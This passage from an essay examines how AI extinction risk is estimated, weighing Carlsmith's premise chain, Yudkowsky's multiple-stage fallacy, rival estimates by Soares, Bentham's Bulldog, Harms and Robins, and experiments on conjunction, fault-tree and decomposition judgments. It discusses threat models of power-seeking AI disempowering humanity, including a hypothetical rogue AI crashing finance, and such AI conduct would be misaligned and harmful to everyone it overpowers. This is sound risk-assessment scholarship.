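The argument also needs a premise about how much risk is too much. The threshold can be very low for cheap precautions. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction amounts to 80,000 deaths on average, which would easily justify some extra safety audits if they removed much of the risk. Showing that one item on the list exceeds the threshold is enough to show that the total does, since the total probability can't be lower than that of the most likely item.

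Measures with greater drawbacks are harder to justify in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI development to go slowly, which would delay any benefits, including new medicines. Many people would accept that delay to avoid a 10% risk of extinction but not a 0.001% risk. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that extinction would cost humanity its entire future, so even people who care most about what AI could achieve in the long run should want to make the risk negligible first. Someone who accepts this argument can support slow development even if the probability of extinction is small, but they have to give great weight to people who don't yet exist, and the list of risks provides no support for doing that.

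### Leaving out the probabilities

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate how likely different levels of harm were in the repository's 24 subdomains. Each expert considered only risks within their own expertise and divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Over three rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own (the *Delphi method*). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years. Assuming that nobody would take additional precautions against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 subdomains.

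The study also illustrates why an author might prefer not to give numbers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no historical record for estimating the risk of misalignment or of extreme concentrations of power. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

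Numbers can also look more precise than they are. For cyberattacks and weapons, the average was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval accounts for the chance that a different sample of similar experts would have given a different average, but not for the chance that such experts are wrong as a group. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and note that slightly different definitions of harm could move some risks above or below 10%.

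It may be unclear what the numbers measure. In a comment on Slattery's summary of the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If the answer is "not much", he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks at all, and people may merely associate AI with them because it is becoming part of everything.

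The figures for separate risks also can't be added up to get a total. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer from the 18 risks that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they didn't ask for that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

Leaving out probabilities also makes it easier for people to agree. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed so widely that no single figure could have satisfied them all. In 2023, hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability, so people who thought the risk was 1% and people who thought it was 50% could both sign it. Critch and Tsimerman hope their stories will have a similar effect. They think many people privately find such scenarios plausible but feel strange bringing them up.

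Some uses of a risk list don't require probabilities. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design. A reviewer can check a system for each problem without knowing which is most common.

The main drawback of a list is that a remote danger looks the same as a likely one. Readers have to weigh the items themselves, and they may go by how vivid or familiar each one is. Saeri and colleagues found a possible example. When they asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24. It came twentieth in the severity ratings, which took probability into account. The comparison is imperfect because the experts could choose any risk as a top concern but rated the severity only of risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's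 own expertise may have seemed more salient, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale didn't measure.

People who agree on a list can also disagree about how likely the risks are. Two people may sign the same statement when one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 50%, and then disagree about what they would give up to reduce it. Authors who distrust percentages could avoid some of this by ranking their items or giving rough ranges. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which of their catastrophes are more likely.

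## Does multiplying premises make the estimate too low?

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, from the crowded early contest to the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

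Silver decided that he had made a mistake, although one surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver had turned his "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so he had little data to build one from.

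Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blamed the six stages. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was writing in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left Trump with a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him 74%. By the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky means reaching a misleadingly low probability by splitting an event into many stages and multiplying. He gives three reasons why it happens:

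- People don't condition fully on the earlier stages. By the time Trump reached the fifth stage, he would have surprised his doubters four times, and they should have come to think of him as a much stronger candidate. Yudkowsky says that even people who know this tend to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.
- People overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages they list may not be necessary. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.
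- People give middling probabilities to every stage. With enough stages, even a likely event then looks almost impossible, and a motivated sceptic can always add more. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially at risk, because they hesitate to write down 90% even where it is right.

Incomplete conditioning could produce most of Silver's error by itself. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any given stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass it 40% of the time. Someone who didn't know which he was would give him a 50% chance at each stage considered separately:

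0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But weak candidates mostly drop out early, so each stage a candidate passes makes it more likely that he is strong. His chance of passing the next stage should therefore rise.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered separately | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Given success in all earlier stages | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% | 11% |

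The 11% is between the two figures that Silver later called appropriate. After four stages, the chance of passing the last two would be 72%, close to the 74% in the markets. These numbers are made up, so the match isn't evidence about what Silver was thinking. But they show that six stages aren't too many to multiply if each probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages.

The market price is an imperfect guide to what Silver should have estimated in August. By March, bettors knew how large Trump's lead was, and a candidate who had barely survived the first four stages would have had worse odds. Using 74% for the last two stages combined and leaving each of the first four at 50% gives only 4.6%. To reach 10%, Silver would have had to raise his figures for some of the earlier stages too.

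### Soares's charge against Carlsmith

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, worried that Carlsmith's estimate came mostly from the same fallacy. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will tend to choose probabilities near 50%. Multiplying n of these gives a total close to 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The six-premise and three-premise versions of Carlsmith's argument both give about 5%, which is between those two numbers.

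Soares thinks the probabilities in a chain should become more extreme as it goes on. If the first few stages that somebody named in advance come true, some underlying cause probably makes the later stages likely too, and whoever chose the stages probably understood something about how events would unfold. Eventually the conditional probabilities should be so close to 100% that splitting the event into more stages would hardly lower the overall estimate.

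Soares's figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then estimated all six premises off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, and got a product of 69%. He took the drop as a sign that using more premises had lowered his estimates, and he thought the true risk was higher than either figure. The drop is weak evidence of that effect, because rounding could explain much of it. Changing his figure for alignment difficulty from 90% to 95% would raise the product to 73% and close about half the gap.

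Carlsmith's answers don't fit the pattern of hedging at 50% on each premise very well. His figures for the six premises ranged from 40% to 95%. If he had given 50% for every premise, going from six premises to three would have multiplied his total by eight, but it fell slightly. This doesn't rule out bias, because the two versions aren't independent.

A bias much milder than hedging at 50% could still matter. Suppose each of six steps really has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones. The total is 26%:

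0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Someone who is slightly too cautious and says 70% each time gets 12%, less than half the right answer:

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

With three steps, the same caution would lower the total from 51% to 34%, so a longer chain magnifies the error. It also magnifies errors in the other direction, since someone who said 90% at each of the six steps would get 53%, about twice the correct figure.

Hedging towards 50% can also raise the final estimate. If six steps each have a 20% chance and a cautious person estimates 30% for each, the product is about eleven times too high. Soares's argument therefore works only where the true probabilities are mostly above 50%. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is far below one in 64, the product of six 50% chances, so hedging would have raised it.

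### The case for multiplying

The product rule is a theorem of probability, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct total, however many steps the chain has. A commenter on a forum repost of Yudkowsky's piece complained that readers can't tell from its title whether the fallacy is using stages at all or making particular mistakes with them. Another worried that the label lets people dismiss an argument just by pointing out that it has stages.

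In replies published alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith argued that some events really are conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold for them to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the chance of that should break it into parts and multiply their probabilities. Many detailed forecasts about technology are also conjunctive, though less obviously. Carlsmith thought a good argument should list all the separate conditions the event requires, without adding others.

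He thought three premises, roughly those of his shorter version, were about the minimum for his own subject. He rejected the suggestion that he had stretched out the argument to lower the estimate, because a reasonable person can be unsure about each premise for largely separate reasons.

Carlsmith dealt with shared causes by making them premises. If Trump's chances depend mostly on whether he is an effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he is one directly, and also allow for him winning even if he isn't. In the example of the strong and weak candidates, doing both gives 11%, compared with 1.6% from the separate estimates.

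For AI, Carlsmith suggested several possible shared causes: a sudden or concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how society responds, or Yudkowsky being right about the whole subject. But he doubted that shared causes connected everything in his chain. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well people respond. He agreed that he would like to work more with shared causes, and said he had been thinking of revising his probability for disempowerment because disempowerment might be more strongly correlated with a trillion dollars of damage than he had assumed.

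Carlsmith conceded very little risk from other routes to catastrophe, because he thought almost any story in which power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe also involves a trillion dollars of damage and a loss of human power. The main exceptions he could think of were cases where the incentives to build such systems are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail anyway. He didn't think these made up more than half the risk from power-seeking AI, and the earlier "percentage point or two" suggests he thought they added much less.

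Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive. He still objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires a chain of conditions, when Soares thought survival was. He also saw no evidence that Carlsmith had the skill to make his conditional probabilities extreme enough.

Yudkowsky's other target was the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going well. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also reasoned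 that if technology advanced far enough to simulate a frozen brain, computers would probably be cheap, so the simulation was unlikely to be too expensive.

Kaufman had considered other routes to revival and found them too unlikely to matter. He admitted that his first version contained too many miscellaneous ways to fail, which together came to 75%, and said he had fixed this in a later version. He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

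However, Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb what they would imply, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's piece gave an example from cryonics, Kaufman's own subject. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that his body would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to account for such implications in about 30 probabilities, and the commenter doubted that he had caught them all.

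Kaufman cited online businesses as evidence that the method works in general. They estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the success rates of each step, and he said these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. But businesses can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so the rates are already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has such data for the end of human control over AI. The forecasting tournament run by the Good Judgment Project might be a closer comparison. A commenter quoted a participant who said that top forecasters used stages "all the time". But this is one person's recollection, and forecasters there answered many questions and learned how their predictions turned out, which gave them a chance to correct a tendency to estimate too low.

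### What the reviewers' answers show

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, argues that chains of premises systematically give estimates that are too low. Its author, who was 75% confident of being largely right, thinks people worry too much about routes to catastrophe that a chain leaves out and too little about causes that make several of its premises true together. For example, someone who believes that society can't resist powerful incentives will expect companies both to build risky systems and to deploy them. Carlsmith's reviewers provide a little data on whether the estimates are too low.

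As an illustration, the author converted the reviewers' probabilities for each premise to log-odds, a scale that spreads out figures close to 0% or 100%, and calculated the correlation for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises. In 13 pairs, reviewers who gave a higher probability for one premise tended to give a higher probability for the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

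The author warned readers to trust this figure "almost not at all". The 15 correlations are not independent, so the calculation isn't strictly valid. Even if such data would be unlikely without a real pattern, it doesn't follow that a real pattern is likely. The author also wondered whether they would have included the calculation if it hadn't supported the argument.

The author's handling of Soares is a further problem. Soares gave figures for three premises in his main answer, and the author spread two of them over the other five premises, which put Soares at 97% or 98% on each. A reviewer who is near the top on almost every premise makes the correlations more positive, and with about a dozen reviewers, one person can make a big difference.

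But even if reviewers' answers to the different premises were perfectly correlated, that wouldn't show that any reviewer had failed to condition properly. Suppose an optimist gives 30% to each of six premises and a pessimist gives 80% to each, both correctly assuming that the earlier premises are true. The pessimist's answers are higher every time because each person brings a general outlook to the whole subject. That makes the answers correlated, but the totals of 0.07% and 26% still accurately express what each person believes. To test whether one person conditions well, we would need several judgements from that person, such as how likely disempowerment seems with and without assuming a trillion-dollar disaster.

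The correlation does matter to a reader who can't decide whom to believe. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that Carlsmith's 2021 figures are right and a 10% chance that Soares's off-the-cuff figures are. Her overall probability should be 11.5%:

0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 0.69 ≈ 0.115

If she averages their answers to each premise in the same proportions and multiplies the six averages, she gets only 7.3%. The averages for the later premises are too low because she is still using her original weights for the two men. Each premise that comes true is evidence in favor of Soares, who thought it more likely, so by the time she reaches the premise about disempowerment, she should give him much more than a tenth of the weight. The LessWrong post gives a similar example of a trader who loses money betting against the market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. He should hesitate to bet against it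 on Thursday, even if he hasn't found a flaw in his reasoning.

### Two low estimates

The debate resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent this and estimated how likely each was to work if the earlier ones had failed.

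| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training keeps them from being dangerously misaligned | 70% |
| Researchers solve alignment by better methods | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The catastrophe happens only if all five fail:

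0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. He also thought his case differed from Silver's. If Trump got through the first three stages, he would very likely get through the rest, but the Bulldog saw no such connection between the ways of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

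Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful but thought the Bulldog had fallen into all three of Yudkowsky's traps. His best evidence is that the Bulldog used the same reason for optimism in both steps about alignment. The step about researchers solving alignment applies only if ordinary training, including *reinforcement learning* (rewarding the behavior they want), has already failed. Yet one of the Bulldog's reasons for expecting them to succeed was that they can shape an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning.

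Harms first took "ordinary training" to mean one technique based on human ratings, but later confirmed that the Bulldog had meant present-day alignment methods in general. This broader meaning increases the overlap, because the failure of all present-day methods would remove more of the Bulldog's reasons for hope at the next step. If the chance that better methods work were 40% instead of 70%, for example, the Bulldog's total would double to 5.2%.

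Harms also objected to the 60% chance that a near miss would save humanity. He argued that the AI would have to do something alarming, and people would have to notice, join together to stop it, succeed, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Harms was himself multiplying stages to argue for a lower probability, so his argument is open to the same questions as the Bulldog's, including whether all five conditions are necessary and whether success at one makes the next more likely.

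He made fun of this kind of reasoning with another example. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI every year for a century, and someone gives each year a 99% chance because that sounds reasonable. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, so the chance of destruction is 63%. Splitting an event into stages can therefore make the risk look too high when survival requires passing every stage.

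The charge that the probabilities are middling is harder to support. The Bulldog's total is close to the 3.1% that five coin tosses would give, but three of the five numbers he multiplied were below 50%. His estimate is low mainly because he thinks two ways of achieving alignment are each likely to work and that a near miss would probably lead to a shutdown. Harms thinks he is wrong about all of these, so their disagreement here is about AI rather than about multiplying premises.

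Harms suggested using only two stages, whether people will build superintelligence and whether it will turn out fine if they do. This would avoid using the same evidence for two kinds of alignment, but the second stage would combine all the questions the Bulldog tried to answer separately. The Bulldog's figures imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligence. Harms thinks anyone who puts that chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

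Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, reached a similar number very differently. He took eleven possible reasons not to expect doom from a list by the podcaster Liron Shapira, skipped one because it repeated another, and treated one as irrelevant. The remaining nine gave him a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. If he had given each of the nine a 50% chance, the result would have been 0.2%. Robins avoided such a low number partly because he was nearly certain where he thought the evidence was clear. For example, he gave a 1% chance to the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence.

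Robins then multiplied the 30.63% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments behave as if it is manageable. These adjustments brought the estimate down to 2.76%. A commenter pointed out that the adjustments largely determined the answer and that Robins might have chosen different ones if his first number had been different.

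Robins called the adjustments *Bayes factors*, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. But a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Applying his factors to the odds gives 3.8%. The three adjustments also overlap. Superforecasters presumably know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong and that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their low estimates may already reflect both facts. Using only the superforecaster adjustment would give about 8%. Robins's estimate may well be too low because he failed to condition, but that failure is in the adjustments he made after finishing the chain.

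### What careful conditioning leaves open

A carefully conditioned chain can still miss other routes to catastrophe. How much this matters depends on what the number is meant to estimate. The Bulldog's chain gives 2.6% for catastrophe from misalignment, but he separately gives about 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. The 2.6% may be a fair estimate of the danger from misalignment, but it would be far too low as an estimate of the total danger from AI.

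A tendency to choose probabilities too close to 50% does little to explain why Carlsmith's estimate is only about 5%. Suppose that caution had moved each of his first five figures a fifth of the way towards 50%. Undoing this would raise timelines and high-impact failures from 65% to about 69% and incentives from 80% to 87.5%, but it would lower alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 37.5%. These changes mostly cancel out, so the total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.5%. To get a much higher total, we would have to think that alignment difficulty or disempowerment was more likely than not, and that needs an argument about AI. Experiments on how people judge a whole event and its parts can show whether the bias is common, but not what the right figures are for these two premises.

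Incomplete conditioning is the most serious of Yudkowsky's three objections, because someone can try to condition each premise on the earlier ones and still not do it fully. Kaufman conceded that his own estimate had this problem, and Carlsmith was considering correcting his. If Carlsmith had raised his probability of disempowerment from 40% to 60%, for example, his total would have been 7.7%.

Fuller conditioning might not raise the estimate, though. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control. He expected this to cause an extreme worldwide backlash, with research bans and intense international cooperation, which would make a later loss of control less likely. Soares thought such a narrow escape was improbable. He also pointed to Covid-19, which cost about $10 trillion, and predicted that even after that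 warning governments wouldn't stop the riskiest research on viruses. Both men tried to imagine a world in which the earlier premises had come true, but they disagreed about how people in it would behave.

This can explain only part of their disagreement. Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 21%, so even if he had been certain of everything after alignment difficulty, his total would have been less than a third of Soares's 69%. Most of the remaining difference comes from alignment difficulty, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and Soares 90%.

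## What experiments show about splitting a probability into parts

In the best-known experiments, people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. This looks like the opposite of Yudkowsky's charge that people who multiply the probabilities of an event's stages get a number that is too low.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between two gambles, one on a single event and the other on a series of events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who pioneered the study of such errors, described some of her gambles in a 1974 article. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Or they could bet on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was slightly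 lower:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, even though that bet was slightly more likely to win, at 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52. Tversky and Kahneman explained these choices by *anchoring*, in which people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. The choices show the direction of the error but not its size, since each pair of bets differed by only about two percentage points.

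Yudkowsky cited these results in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), ten years before he wrote about the multiple-stage fallacy, and described human extinction as a disjunctive event. He also reported Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman told 88 undergraduates about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher answers.

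A detailed story about an AI catastrophe could seem too likely for the same reason. But nobody in these experiments estimated the parts and multiplied them. People were told the probabilities for the marble bags and only had to combine them. Carlsmith could multiply easily, but he had to estimate the 40% for alignment difficulty himself. The experiments are a good reason to do the multiplication on paper instead of judging the whole by feel, but they don't show whether the numbers being multiplied are too low.

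The same mental slip could even cause both errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, discuss theories in which people estimate a probability by calling examples to mind, with some random error. Suppose that someone misreads one example in ten, counting a success as a failure or the reverse. An event with an 80% chance then looks like 74%:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

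If there are six such events, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is 26%. With the same error rate, someone who judges the whole sequence at once would say 31%, while someone who judges each event separately and multiplies would get 16%. This simplified model shows that Bar-Hillel's result and Yudkowsky's charge are compatible.

AI models now do well on many conjunction problems. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the conjunction rule on between 0% and 10% of 50 items. Their success may depend on the wording, though. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev compared the chance that a person had a certain job with the chance that the person had that job and belonged to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the original version and wrong in all 500 to an edited version. Jev may have learned the famous puzzle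 without learning the rule.

### Causes that a list leaves out

For *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students why cars fail to start. They showed each student a diagram of possible causes and asked how many of every 100 failures each one was responsible for. The full diagram had six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Some students saw a shorter one with three of the named causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gave the average answers:

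| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Three causes removed (29 students) | Other three removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
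| Consistent answer for "all other" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Leaving a cause out of a diagram of why cars fail to start doesn't make that cause rarer, so the students should have moved its share to "all other problems". One group moved only about 16% of that share and the other 28%, and they gave the rest to the causes still shown. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to what was missing. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that cars failed to start less often.

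People gave a cause more importance in total when a diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail across the whole diagram made little difference.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also found that people assign too little probability to the "all other" category, and considered three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong in the category, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important ones. Someone reading a list of dangers by AI researchers could reasonably trust them to have included the biggest one they knew of, but the list could still omit dangers they hadn't thought of.

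A chain of premises also leaves things out. Carlsmith thought he would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that his premises didn't cover, and the car study is a reason to wonder whether that was enough. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median researcher gave "other" 20%, more than any of the five named scenarios, but we can't tell whether that was enough either. To test whether the researchers were consistent, someone could remove two of the scenarios from half the questionnaires and see how much "other" went up.

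### Unpacking an event

Tversky and Derek Koehler's general explanation, proposed in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. *Unpacking* a description means spelling out some of the possibilities it covers, for example by changing a death from "natural causes" to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes". People give this unpacked description a higher probability.

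The theory gives each description an amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is then:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 20 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has a support of 80. The judged probability of catastrophe is then 20/100, or 20%. If an author replaces the word "catastrophe" with a list of misuse, accidents and loss of control, each item may remind readers of ways a catastrophe could happen. The support might rise to 35, which would raise the probability to 35/115, or about 30%. If the author instead lists things that could prevent a catastrophe, the support for the alternative might rise from 80 to 130, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to 20/150, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler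 confirmed both effects in experiments.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people treat the extra detail as a hint that the experimenter thinks the event is likely. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equaled the last digit of the person's own telephone number. The digit wasn't a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

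Support theory predicts that a list of dangers will make catastrophe seem more likely, even to a reader who already knew about every danger on it. Slovic and colleagues describe how this could happen with nuclear waste. An engineer goes through all the ways radioactivity could escape from a salt bed, explaining that each is very improbable, and the audience leaves thinking they hadn't realised so much could go wrong.

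A chain of premises might have the opposite effect, although Tversky and Koehler didn't test this. A list of six conditions for a catastrophe is also a list of six ways it could fail to happen, so it unpacks the alternative. This effect would give Yudkowsky's charge some support, and would also apply to the table in which Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe. The comparison is loose, because people in the experiments judged whole events directly and didn't multiply probabilities.

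People can value a part more than the whole when the part is described in more detail. Yudkowsky reports a 1993 study in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group would pay $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another $13.90 for cover on both flights, and a third $7.44 for cover on the entire trip, flights included.

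Later experiments found limits to the theory. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, cite an earlier study in which the total was below 100%. Their own experiments found totals both above and below what the rules of probability allow. Unpacking therefore often influences people's judgements, but nobody can use it to calculate a standard correction for a list.

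Some AI systems behave in a similar way. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on questions with three possible answers, exactly one of which was right. Both models gave "one answer or the other" a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they gave the two answers separately, by 13.7 percentage points for Jev and 4.1 for Qwen. People who use AI forecasters to add up a list of risks could therefore run into the same problem.

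### Does splitting make estimates more accurate?

The evidence so far concerns whether people's answers are consistent with one another. To find out whether splitting a question makes answers more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students up to five questions about quantities, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, such as the number of smokers and how much they smoked, and the researchers combined those estimates. Splitting gave significantly better answers in nine of 13 comparisons across three groups of students, and worse answers in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten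 or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting hardly helped with the number of American families, which students could already estimate well.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities directly or in parts, using ten questions. Splitting made people more accurate on five of the six very large quantities. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But splitting made people less accurate on three of the four smaller quantities. For the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year, the typical error rose from a factor of about 5 to a factor of 47.

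MacGregor and Armstrong think splitting works best when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high. In the Argentine question, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, so estimating the parts didn't help.

Carlsmith's question meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the others. His reviewers disagreed enormously about disempowerment, which suggests that people don't find this part easy. Carlsmith also warned that errors about alignment difficulty and disempowerment may go in the same direction. It is also unclear whether the benefit for very large quantities extends to very small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong mention a one-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism as another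 kind of extreme number, but they didn't test any such probabilities. Most estimates of AI risk are much larger anyway.

Another difference is that people who make arguments about AI usually choose their own parts, whereas Armstrong and colleagues chose the parts before anyone answered and picked ones that people were likely to know something about. In a small side test, 11 students who split up two questions themselves did worse than 11 who used a ready-made version, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

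More recent tests have used AI forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and answered the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main event. The researchers measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

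The smaller questions improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.132. There is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that this wasn't luck. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with smaller questions did better 94.4% of the time. The extra research that came with the smaller questions, some of it two days newer, may also have helped. Most importantly, Gemini used the answers as extra information for its own judgement rather than multiplying them, so the result supports thinking about the parts more than it supports a premise chain.

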